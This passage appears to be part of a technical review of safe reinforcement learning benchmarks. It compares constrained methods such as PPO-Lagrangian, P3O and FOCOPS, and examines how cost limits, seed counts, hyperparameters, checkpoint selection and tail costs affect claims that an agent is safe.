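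Each task has three levels of difficulty, which gives 24 settings. Tomilin and colleagues tested seven constrained methods and, for comparison, unconstrained PPO. They trained each method ten times in each setting, for 500 million steps per run, and estimated the final policies' average reward and cost over 128 episodes. They call a method safe in a setting if its average cost is below 25, and best if it has the highest reward among the safe methods.

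| Method | How it handles cost | Settings where safe | Settings where best |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 of 24 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward with a fixed weight | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts the weight during training | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the weight with damping against oscillations | 79% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Tells the agent how much of its budget remains | 25% | 1 |
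| P3O | Raises a penalty while the limit is broken | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Fits the policy to an ideal constrained update | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Reduces cost when over the limit, otherwise improves reward | 58% | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian is arguably the safest method here, and P3O is arguably the best performer. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit in only one setting, where its cost was 25.3, but it often stayed safe by giving up reward. On the hardest Goal task, its reward was 7.0 at a cost of 18.8, while P3O's reward was 56.0 at a cost of 23.5, also within the limit.

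The percentage of safe settings counts every failure equally, however far the cost exceeds the limit. P3O failed in seven settings, with costs between 25.2 and 29.0, while PPO-Sauté failed in 18, with costs as high as 480.5. A designer who could tolerate an average cost of 29 would consider P3O safe in all 24 settings and have good reason to prefer it. During training, however, P3O violated the limit more than PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS did on most of the easy-level tasks.

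The sharp cutoff on cost also decides which method wins on some tasks. On the easiest Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian ranked best with a reward of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS earned a higher reward of 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 disqualified it. The 0.2 difference in cost could be measurement error.

Two of the wins went to PPO, which doesn't take the cost limit into account. Its costs in those settings were 20.2 and 21.8, so an agent could stay within the limit just by maximising reward. Such settings test how well a method learns the task, but they give no evidence that it can respect a constraint. P3O won the hardest version of the walking task, where a six-legged robot has to keep four of its feet off the ground. Its reward was 0.1, while methods that broke the limit earned up to 17.5. No method found a policy that was both safe and useful, so this win does not show that P3O solved the task.

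Tomilin and colleagues conclude that no method dominates, and their results support this. Their constraint limits the expected discounted cost from every starting state, but they test it less strictly, by averaging undiscounted costs over episodes. A policy could therefore score as safe while exceeding the limit from some starting states.

### Learning from camera images

In most of these experiments, the agent receives a list of numbers that already contains the information it needs to find hazards. Safety Gym's default distance sensors, for example, compute their readings directly from the positions of the objects. Each sensor detects only one kind of object, so the agent never has to work out whether an object is a hazard or a goal.

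Tomilin and colleagues removed this help by training PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, taken from a camera either on the robot or outside it. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy, even at the easiest level. PPO, which ignores the safety constraint, also failed on these tasks, so the constraint was not the only source of difficulty.

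On the three navigation tasks, all four methods earned less reward with the robot's own camera than with the usual sensor readings, and less still with the outside camera. With the outside camera, none of them learned to push the block to its goal. The constrained methods also had more trouble staying within the safety limit, so they lost reward without becoming safer. Results also varied more between training runs. A high safety score on the standard tasks is therefore weak evidence about a robot that has to recognise hazards through a camera.

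### A different ranking on industrial problems

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) uses planning problems from industry instead of robots. In its nine environments, an agent decides, for example, which power generators to switch on, how much stock to order, how to blend raw materials or when to service a compressor. The agent incurs a cost when it breaks an operating limit, such as by exceeding a storage capacity or restarting a generator too soon.

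For most of these problems, unlike the robot tasks, standard optimisation software can compute the best possible reward under all the constraints, so researchers can see how much reward a safe policy gives up. Ramanujam and colleagues compared eight methods on eight case studies, and counted a problem as reasonably solved if a method came within 35 percent of the optimal reward at a cost below 25. At least one method met this standard in five of the case studies, but none did in the blending problem or in two production-scheduling problems.

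They rank methods without a pass mark. First they discard any method that another beats on both reward and violation. They score the rest with

$$S_\alpha=\alpha\,\tilde R-(1-\alpha)\,\tilde C,$$

where $\tilde R$ and $\tilde C$ are the reward and violation, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the weight on reward. At $\alpha = 0$ only safety matters, and at $\alpha = 1$ only reward does. The best method is the one with the highest score over the widest range of $\alpha$.

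| Method | Within the limit | Not beaten on both measures | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| CPO | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| P3O | 3 | 2 | 0 |

TRPO-Lagrangian came first on all three counts, while P3O, which won most often in CRAX, was never best. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that P3O's penalty may adapt too slowly or erratically when a small change in an action can break a limit. Such violations are common in scheduling, where a slightly different decision can start another task or use up a machine's time.

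CRAX tests PPO-Lagrangian where SafeOR-Gym tests TRPO-Lagrangian, which uses the same kind of penalty with a different training algorithm. Together with Safety Gym, the two studies give fairly consistent evidence that Lagrangian methods meet an average-cost limit more often than other methods. The evidence that any one method earns the most reward while meeting the limit is much weaker.

The difference in scoring also affects how methods rank. In seven case studies, no other method beat TRPO-Lagrangian on both measures, but it stayed within the limit in only five case studies overall, so it must have broken the limit in at least two of those seven. In those cases, Safety Gym's rule would have ranked it below any method that met the limit. SafeOR-Gym's scoring suits a user who can trade some violations for profit, but not one whose limit is a legal requirement.

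### Contacts, harm and the limit of 25

The cost functions in these benchmarks mostly count events, regardless of how much harm each one would do. In Safety Gym, a step at the edge of a hazard zone incurs the same cost as a step at its centre, and brushing against a vase incurs the same cost as knocking it across the floor. In the easier constrained versions of the Goal and Push tasks, hitting the vase or the pillar, respectively, incurs no cost. CRAX grades some of its costs. Its cost for stepping into a hazard zone, for example, grows with how far the foot goes in. But the block in its Push task can pass through hazards without incurring a cost, and a speed violation incurs the same cost however fast the robot is going.

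The usual cost limit of 25 is a convention. Safety Gym provides cost functions but leaves the limit to the designer, and Ray and colleagues chose 25 for their experiments. The Safety-Gymnasium, OmniSafe, SafeOR-Gym and CRAX studies all used the same number, although their costs measure different things. In Safety Gym, a limit of 25 allows the robot to spend 2.5 percent of a 1,000-step episode in unsafe contact. CRAX episodes last between 200 and 2,000 steps, depending on the task. If each unsafe step cost 1, the same limit would allow 12.5 percent of steps to be unsafe in the shortest episodes and 1.25 percent in the longest.

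In SafeOR-Gym's production-scheduling problems, the cost is the sum of the number of stock limits broken, the number of times a task starts without its equipment, and a penalty for proposing an impossible batch size. The simulator corrects impossible batch sizes before carrying them out, so part of the cost comes from actions that never happen. A cost of 25 here is therefore not comparable to the same number of steps in a hazard zone.

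The choice of limit also affects how much reward the agent earns. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. The method adapted to each, but reward fell much more when the limit was lowered from 25 to 15 than it rose when the limit was raised from 25 to 35. A designer therefore cannot use a comparison at 25 to judge how much reward the agent would lose under a stricter limit.

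Safety Gym also combines all its dangers into one constraint. The simulator provides a separate cost for each kind of danger, but in their experiments Ray and colleagues used a single cost that is 1 if anything unsafe happens at that step. A robot that never enters a hazard zone but hits a moving gremlin at 24 steps of every episode therefore meets the limit, just like a robot that spends 24 steps in a hazard zone and never hits anything. If the gremlins stood for people and the hazard zones for wet paint, a designer would want very different limits for the two. A step that involves both dangers also has a cost of 1, so the total doesn't show whether they occurred together.

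### A cost of exactly 25.00

Some methods reach the cost limit by ending the episode. OmniSafe includes "early-terminated" versions of PPO and TRPO, which stop an episode once its accumulated cost reaches a set bound. Ji and colleagues explain in a footnote to the OmniSafe results that this is why some of these methods have a reported cost of exactly 25.00.

Suppose a policy drives straight through hazards and would build up a cost of 200 in a full episode. With the rule in place, the simulator stops the episode at the 25th unsafe step and records a cost of 25. If this happens in every episode, the average is 25.00 with no variation, which satisfies the CMDP constraint that the average cost be at most 25. The same policy would fail in every setting under CRAX's rule, which requires a cost below 25.

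Stopping the episode can still teach the agent to avoid hazards, because it loses the reward it could have earned in the remaining steps. But an average of exactly 25.00 suggests that the agent used up its whole budget in every episode. The average also doesn't show what the robot would do next, which matters outside a simulator because a real vehicle in a dangerous place still has to get out of it.

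Knowing the episode length would help readers interpret such a result. An agent with a reported cost of 25 is in danger half of the time if the episode lasts 50 steps, but 2.5 percent of the time if it lasts 1,000.

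## Do the rankings hold with more training runs and other settings?

Ray and colleagues trained each method three times per task in Safety Gym, and Tomilin and colleagues trained each method ten times per setting in CRAX. Both ranked the methods by averages over those runs. The averages could change with another set of runs or with different hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate.

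### One method, many policies

Each training run starts from a seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices, including the policy network's initial weights, the actions the agent tries and the layouts it encounters. Small early differences can grow because the agent learns from the experience its own policy collects. An agent that reaches a few goals early gets more practice at reaching goals, while one that hits several hazards first may learn to stand still.

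Suppose a method produces a policy with an average cost of 15 in four runs out of five, and one with an average cost of 100 in the fifth. The method's true average is 32, which breaks a limit of 25. But a three-run study has a 0.8³, or about 51 percent, chance of including no bad runs, in which case it would report an average cost of 15 with no variation between runs. A ten-run study would still miss the problem about 11 percent of the time.

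Researchers had documented this problem in ordinary reinforcement learning by 2018. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Henderson and colleagues (2018) changed only the seed of several standard algorithms and got learning curves that did not overlap. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found that comparisons on a set of Atari video games, with five runs per game, had a false-positive rate above 50 percent, so adding pure noise to an algorithm would look like an improvement about half the time. They recommended confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. With these methods, several widely cited improvements disappeared or reversed.

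### Twenty runs per method in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues measured the effect of seeds on safe reinforcement learning. They trained all eight of their methods with 20 seeds on the easiest version of each CRAX task, and computed 95 percent confidence intervals for the averages. The textbook formula for such an interval is

$$\bar{x}\ \pm\ t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average over $n$ runs, $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $t$ is a factor that corrects for small samples. This factor is 4.3 for three runs and 2.1 for twenty, so a small study has a wide interval for two reasons.

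The half-width of an interval, which is the distance from the average to either end, fell from about 90 percent of the average with two seeds to 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five, then shrank slowly. These figures combine reward and cost over all tasks and methods. If a half-width of 22 percent applied to an average cost of 22, the interval would run from about 17 to 27 and include the limit of 25. With three seeds, the methods' intervals overlapped for most of training, so their order was unclear.

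The number of seeds needed varies by task. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5 percent on the Goal and Circle tasks, but about 30 percent on Push and on two of the walking tasks. Even with 20 seeds, it was still about 30 percent on the hardest tasks, because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

A narrow interval can also be misleading. On Push and on Reach, the task with the robot arm, the intervals were narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. The same paper also reports very different rewards on Reach for the same settings and length of training. P3O averaged 98.6 over ten runs in the main comparison and 31.4 over three runs in a separate experiment, while PPO-Lagrangian averaged 100.2 and 56.8. Seeds may not explain the whole gap, because the paper describes two ways of measuring reward, one on separate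 test episodes and the other on the training episodes.

Many of CRAX's safety verdicts were also close. The seven constrained methods exceeded the limit in 57 of 168 cases, and in ten of those the average cost was below 25.5. In another 13 cases, a method passed with a cost of 24.5 or more. More runs could reverse some of these verdicts. If the limit were 25.5, CRPO would be safe in 75 percent of settings instead of 58 percent. PPO-Lagrangian would be safe in all of them, so it would still rank first on safety.

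### Changing a setting unrelated to safety

Most of the methods in CRAX build on PPO, which uses the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. A clipping value, ε, removes the incentive to push this ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε. A smaller ε makes learning more cautious. Tomilin and colleagues used ε = 0.3 in their main comparison. They took their basic settings from the robot simulator Brax, whose developers had tuned them for walking and running without constraints.

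They then varied one setting at a time on the easiest versions of three tasks, with three seeds each. The table shows the effect of lowering the clipping value to 0.1, with average costs in brackets. FOCOPS does not use this setting, so it has one result per task.

| Method | Push, ε = 0.3 | Push, ε = 0.1 | Reach, ε = 0.3 | Reach, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 (24.6) | 81.2 (24.9) | 38.0 (25.6) | 108.7 (24.3) |
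| PPO-PID | 31.4 (25.2) | 81.4 (25.1) | 48.8 (25.4) | 94.6 (24.1) |
| P3O | 34.0 (25.3) | 82.1 (25.9) | 28.9 (32.2) | 116.4 (22.1) |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 (24.2) | – | 112.9 (24.3) | – |

On Push, FOCOPS led by a wide margin at the default clipping value and was last after the value was changed. On Reach, the same change took P3O from well over the cost limit to below it and quadrupled its reward. Using the same default settings for every method therefore favored FOCOPS over the three PPO-based methods, because the poor clipping value held them back and had no effect on FOCOPS. Three of FOCOPS's six wins in the main comparison were on the three versions of Push.

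Three runs is a small sample, especially on tasks where three-run intervals had been misleading. But chance is an unlikely explanation, because all three methods improved by a similar amount on Push, and their rewards were between 67 and 75 at an intermediate value of 0.2. It is less certain that FOCOPS would lose to well-tuned rivals, because its own reward on Push rose to 71.2 in a longer experiment that changed one of its other settings.

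After the change, the three PPO-based methods were less than one point apart on Push and 0.2 points apart on Goal. On those tasks, a setting that all three share affected reward much more than the choice between their ways of handling cost.

Cost was more stable than reward. On Goal and Push, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS exceeded the limit by at most about 1.5, except in one configuration of PPO-PID, which had a cost of 28.3. P3O was less reliable, and a lower learning rate raised its cost on Reach to 49.8. PPO-Sauté depended heavily on the discount factor it applies to later costs when it tracks the remaining budget. With a factor of 0.95, its costs were between 84 and 102. With 0.999, it met the limit on all three tasks, but its reward on Goal and Push was negative.

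These results support the benchmark evidence that Lagrangian methods usually end up close to the cost limit, but they cast doubt on rankings by reward, at least when the researchers have not tuned each method.

### How sensitive is the Lagrange multiplier?

Lagrangian methods have additional settings. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Spoor and colleagues, used four navigation tasks in its 2025 version and added four speed-limit tasks in a later version.

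At a cost limit of 25, the fixed multiplier that brought the average cost to the limit was 0.73 for pushing a box and 4.33 for pressing buttons. At a limit of 10, the multipliers were 2.24 and 7.95. A fixed multiplier tuned on one task, or at one limit, can therefore be a poor baseline on another. Updating the multiplier automatically avoids much of this problem. In the 2025 version, automatic updates matched the best fixed multiplier on two of the four tasks and did better on the other two.

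The evidence on improved update rules is mixed. Stooke and colleagues reported that their PID version, which dampens the multiplier's oscillations, improved performance and robustness to hyperparameters. Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between the PID version and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. Spoor and colleagues found that the PID version could reduce oscillations but did not consistently perform better, and concluded that it needs careful tuning. However, their eight-task version tested only one PID configuration, a common one that switches off the term that responds to rising cost, so it does not show how well the full method can perform.

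Results also differ on how sensitive the standard multiplier update is to its settings. Belouadah and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian was much more sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate than their own method, CSPO. In CRAX, by contrast, a tenfold increase in the multiplier's learning rate left PPO-Lagrangian's final cost between 24.5 and 25.2 on Goal and Push, although it raised the cost on Reach from 24.0 to 28.3. These findings can both be true, because the CSPO results cover the whole course of training, while the CRAX figures come from the end, after the multiplier has had 500 million steps to settle.

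Spoor and colleagues found that the best update rule varied between tasks, and between cost limits on the same task. They also warn that a method can stay within the limit on average over ten runs and still break it in individual runs, which matters to a designer who trains one policy and deploys it.

Readers can sometimes use the published standard deviation to detect violations that an average hides. If five or more costs all lie between 0 and 25, their standard deviation cannot exceed about 14. In OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, PPO-Lagrangian has an average cost of 13.82, plus or minus 24.62, on a harder version of the car's Goal task, so some of the costs in that average must have been above 25.

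### Choosing the best checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. Researchers often save many and report the best one, which can make an unsafe method look safe. Suppose a run has ten checkpoints, each with a true average cost of 27, and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the ten measurements will average about 24. A researcher who reports it will usually claim that the policy meets a cost limit of 25, although all ten checkpoints exceed it.

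Choosing a checkpoint by reward alone may pick one from a period when the agent exceeded its cost limit. A Lagrangian method's cost can swing above and below the limit during training, and reward tends to be higher when the agent takes more risk.

Choosing the checkpoint on one set of episodes and testing it on another avoids the bias that comes from using the same data for both. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a benchmark for steering ships, recommends training on data from January to September, choosing checkpoints and hyperparameters on October, and reporting results for November and December. Its original experiments chose checkpoints on the test data, which a reanalysis found had raised the score by 0.13 percentage points on average and 0.32 at most. Even a small bias can change whether a method appears to meet its safety constraint when its cost is close to the limit.

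Always using the last checkpoint avoids having to select one, but performance can deteriorate late in training. In the ship benchmark, using October data to choose the checkpoint also avoided the deteriorated ones.

### Testing a different policy from the one that trained

During training, many agents sample their actions from a distribution around an average action, so that they try new things. For testing, researchers often remove this randomness and have the agent always take the average action. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) evaluates its PPO agent this way, over ten episodes at a time. Some randomness remains because the simulator is deterministic and the paper therefore adds random noise to every agent's actions in both training and testing.

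Removing the randomness from an agent's actions can change its cost. Suppose a robot's average action takes it past a hazard with 10 centimetres to spare, and random actions shift its path by a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The robot then enters the hazard in about 2 percent of passes, but it never does if it always takes the average action. The lower figure is the relevant one if the designer will deploy the robot without randomness. It can't support a claim about safety during training, when the robot's actions still varied randomly.

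Comparisons also need to use the same procedure for every method. Sootla and colleagues normally saved their policies and tested them separately. When they compared their method with PID-Lagrangian, they scored every method on its training data instead, because Stooke and colleagues had done so.

### Removing the worst results

OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares the costs of several methods during training, using five seeds on each of four tasks. It judges stability partly by "extremes", meaning the largest constraint violations, and concludes that the PID method markedly reduces them compared with PPO-Lagrangian. But its plots leave out outliers beyond three standard deviations, which can include the largest violations, so they cannot establish that this conclusion holds for the most severe ones.

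Such a filter can remove every high-cost episode. For example, a policy might have a cost of 0 in 92 of every 100 episodes and 100 in the other eight. Its average cost is 8 and its standard deviation is about 27, so the cutoff is about 89. The filter deletes all eight high-cost episodes, and the plot shows a cost of zero throughout.

The interquartile mean has a similar weakness when applied to cost. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it for returns. After an initial comparison with three seeds, the paper added six more, discarded the two best and two worst of the nine runs, and averaged the middle five. This is a reasonable way to describe typical reward when a few runs differ greatly from the rest. But a method that far exceeds its cost limit in two of nine runs could still appear to be well within it. If seven runs had a cost of 10 and two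 had a cost of 200, the interquartile mean would be 10, while the ordinary mean would be about 52.

### What a fair comparison costs

A fair comparison gives each method the same opportunity for tuning rather than the same settings. Researchers should tune on one group of seeds and report results on another. Among the settings that meet the cost limit, they should pick those with the highest reward, because picking by reward alone favours unsafe settings. They should also publish the cost of each run and test more than one limit. For the Goal task, Spoor and colleagues suggest limits of 15 and 40, two points where reward responds differently to a change in cost.

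The number of runs depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that confirming an improvement of 5 percentage points takes 16 runs per method, while 3 points take 44 and 2 points take 99. These numbers agree with a standard approximation,

$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^{2},$$

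where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. With this many runs, a study has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. If costs vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5, telling an average of 24 from an average of 26 takes about 100 runs per method. Testing each policy on more episodes does not remove this variation, because it comes from training.

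Few research groups would have the computing power to test this many runs and settings on older simulators. Spoor and colleagues carried out 2,480 training runs at about 23 core-hours each, for a total of about 57,000 core-hours, or 148 days on a 16-core machine. These runs compared three ways of choosing the multiplier, all with PPO, with ten runs per setting. At the same rate, trying ten settings for each of eight methods on eight tasks, with three seeds each, would take about 44,000 core-hours before the final comparison could begin.

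Simulators that run on graphics processors shorten training considerably. Tomilin and colleagues completed all their CRAX experiments in two weeks on one Nvidia H100 processor, and estimate that the equivalent work in Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. A full run of unconstrained PPO on Reach took 13 minutes. At that speed, 100 runs would take about 22 hours.

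## Can an agent meet its average limit and still be unsafe?

Two policies with the same average cost can spread that cost very differently over their episodes, and two training runs that end at the same average can differ widely in how many unsafe steps the agent took during training. More training runs give a better estimate of a method's average cost, but that estimate doesn't show either difference.

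### The worst ten episodes in a hundred

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard methods on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with the Point robot. PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 are the easier and harder constrained versions of the Goal task, and PointButton1 is the easier version of the Button task. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes, with a new layout every time and no randomness in the robot's actions. They measured tail cost (CVaR) as the average cost of the ten highest-cost episodes, the worst 10 percent. They called a policy tail-safe if its tail cost was at most 25, the usual limit for the average over all episodes.

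| Method | Task | Runs | Return | Average cost | Worst 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
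| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

SAC-Lagrangian adds an adjustable penalty to SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that keeps learning from stored experience. No entry in the table is tail-safe, with tail costs from 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

Eight of the nine entries also broke the limit on average cost, so they would have failed a standard benchmark anyway. The exception, CPO on PointGoal1, would pass, although its return was about a ninth of that of the best methods. Its ten worst episodes contributed about 14 of its average cost of 19, and the other 90 averaged less than 6.

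A second experiment in the same paper produced similar cases. On a task where the robot pushes a box, SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76, so the ten worst episodes accounted for nearly all of the cost. Its return was about zero. On Hopper, where a one-legged figure must run without exceeding a speed limit, three PPO-Lagrangian policies had a combined average cost of 7.5, so none of them can have averaged more than 22.5. At least one was still not tail-safe.

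Each entry in the table rests on only one to four training runs, and the highest figure comes from a single run. Training lasted only one million steps. Belouadah and colleagues trained for ten million on a Goal task with the same robot, and their PPO-Lagrangian agents reached a return of 21.8 at an average cost of 22.0, compared with 10.2 and 55 here. Longer training might bring more of these methods within the average limit. It might also shrink the tails, but an average cost of 22 is compatible with a tail cost of more than 200.

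Sootla and colleagues had found the same problem in 2022, when they introduced Sauté RL. They plotted the median, quartiles and outliers of episode cost from five training runs, with 100 test episodes for each policy. In a double-pendulum balancing task with a cost limit of 40, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely, and some episodes looked like those of an unconstrained agent. The policies favored the task from some starting positions and safety from others, and the high and low costs balanced out in the average. Randomness in the simulator could not explain the variation, because the simulator was deterministic.

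### Why stricter constraints did not help

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail within the limit on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. They tested four families of stricter constraint in 38 training runs, each with a different configuration and a single seed.

| Family | How it works | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gating | Predicts whether the agent can still avoid a violation, pursues reward where it can and reduces danger elsewhere | 13 |
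| Budget as state | Tells the agent how much of its budget remains, as in Sauté RL, and penalises it once the budget runs out | 4 |
| Tail-driven Lagrangian | Adjusts the penalty weight using the worst or most variable recent episodes instead of the average | 12 |
| Tail prediction for each action | Predicts a range of future costs for every action and penalises the upper end of that range | 9 |

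All four families failed in the same way. As Tetteh and Fleming made the constraints stricter, the return fell towards zero, while the tail cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the two families they tested had almost no return and tail costs between 200 and 420. There were 38 runs, but the evidence on final policies is more limited. For PointGoal1, the paper compares 17 policies under the 100-episode test, including one trained without a constraint. Some of the other runs recorded only average cost.

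The tail-driven Lagrangian also had a weak signal to learn from. It estimated the tail, meaning the worst 10 percent of episodes, from the ten most recent episodes, so each estimate used only one episode.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards lie where the robot must go to do its task, so any penalty strong enough to keep it away from the hazards also keeps it from the goals, but they did not isolate the cause. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, describe one way a strict constraint can destroy the return. Suppose an agent can enter a room or stay outside. Inside the room, one action earns a reward safely and another can cause harm. The best policy is to enter and take the safe action. Early in training, however, the agent sometimes takes the harmful action, so it can reduce its cost by entering less often.

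CPO with a limit of zero gets stuck in this example. While the agent is over the limit, CPO makes whichever small change to its policy reduces cost the most, regardless of the effect on reward. Wagner and colleagues show that the agent then never becomes more likely to enter the room, although it could have learned to behave safely inside.

This explains the lost return but not the high tail costs that remained. In Tetteh and Fleming's recordings of another method, the costliest navigation episodes accumulated violations over long stretches. A possible reason is that a robot that has never learned to drive well may stay in a hazard zone once it enters.

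### Why running tasks came out differently

The same paper reports much better results on four running tasks, where each step the agent takes above a speed limit has a cost of 1. Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, combines a predictor of tail costs with exploration that favours actions whose consequences are still uncertain. It was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and in four out of five runs on Walker2d. The remaining Walker2d run had a tail cost of 28.3.

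On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC had a return of 2,868 and no violations in any test episode. SAC-Lagrangian had a higher return of 3,255, but its average cost was 308 and its tail cost was 597.

Simpler methods also controlled the tail cost. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised average predicted cost instead of tail cost was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper. In a single run on HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian had a tail cost of zero when its training limit was 10 instead of 25, although its return was only 1,693. A lower limit on the average can therefore control the tail on some tasks without special treatment of the worst episodes.

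In this comparison, no method was tail-safe on any of the four navigation tasks, and no average return on those tasks exceeded 8. Tetteh and Fleming link the difference to how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and successful. OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in all of its test episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5 percent of them on Walker2d. The median return of its safe episodes was above 2,900 on both tasks. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but they made up only 7 percent of all episodes.

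A runner can keep to the same safe speed in every episode, but a navigating robot has to find a safe route through a new layout each time. Tetteh and Fleming trained OQ-SAC on versions of PointGoal1 with one to 16 hazards to see whether the number matters.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within the limit | Worst 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | -0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
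| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail cost rose with the number of hazards, except in the two-hazard version. But each row is a single training run, and none of the policies was tail-safe. Tetteh and Fleming also kept the penalty weight fixed, so a heavier penalty might have brought the one-hazard version within the limit.

The version with two hazards had the highest share of episodes within the limit, but the six episodes that exceeded it must have averaged a cost of at least 177. A designer who looked only at how often the agent broke the limit would have picked this policy as the safest.

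### Episodes with no violation at all

A limit of 25 also allows some unsafe steps in every episode. Wagner and colleagues ask for none, and measure the share of episodes with zero cost. Their method, SB-TRPO, is meant to avoid the trap in the room example. Each update must achieve at least a set fraction of the largest cost reduction possible in that update. They set this fraction to 75 percent, which leaves some freedom to improve the reward.

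The experiments compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each. The ten other methods all had a cost limit of zero. The table shows some of the results for the harder version of the Goal task with the Point robot. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO that considers only safe policies at each update.

| Method | Return | Average cost | Episodes with zero cost |
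|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| C-TRPO | -2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |
| CPO | -1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |

SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 would meet the usual limit of 25. But about a third of its episodes included a violation, and the average cost of those episodes was about 56. Every method with a higher share of safe episodes had returns near or below zero. Even with a limit of zero, no method was both reliably safe and useful on this task.

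SB-TRPO did much better on other tasks. It had zero cost in every episode on Hopper and in 98 percent of episodes on Swimmer, both speed-limit tasks, and in 99 percent on a task where a car has to drive in circles without crossing a boundary. The car task involves navigation, but its boundary stays in the same place. This suggests that the difficulty in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments comes from scattered, changing hazards rather than from navigation itself.

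Wagner and colleagues also report a "safe reward", which counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero, so an agent gets no credit for unsafe success. But when returns are negative, violating the constraint can raise the score. C-TRPO had a safe reward of -2.2 on the Goal task, while a policy that violated the constraint in every episode would have scored 0. The measure is only useful alongside the share of safe episodes.

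### Long violations and short ones

Total cost does not reflect how long each violation lasted. A robot that touches the edge of a hazard zone eight times for one step each has the same cost as a robot that stays inside for eight steps in a row. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) argues that the long violation is usually more harmful. The agent also learns less from the long violation, because it learns where the danger begins from steps near the edge.

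They propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each batch of training episodes $D$, they compute

$$m_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{\ell_\tau}{T_\tau},$$

where $\ell_\tau$ is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in episode $\tau$ and $T_\tau$ is the length of that episode. They divide training into thirds and, in each third, average $m_D$ over the worst 10 percent of batches. A score of 0.5 means that in these batches the agent spent about half of an episode in a single violation.

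Eckel and colleagues tested the measure on Circle2D, a simple task where an agent moves towards the centre of a forbidden circle and has to stop at the edge. Episodes last 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. On the hardest level, CPO had a cost rate of 0.11, as did WCSAC, a version of SAC that constrains the tail cost. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, or about 10 and 25 consecutive steps in violation.

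CPO therefore explored more safely by this measure, but its final policy was less safe. That policy had an average cost of 8.3, over the limit, compared with 0.01 for WCSAC's. Someone who supervises the training and someone who only uses the finished policy would choose different methods.

An agent that ignores the constraint can also have a low EMCC. TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.19 in the last third because it had learned to drive a short route straight through the forbidden area. Its final policies had an average cost of 9. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the average cost.

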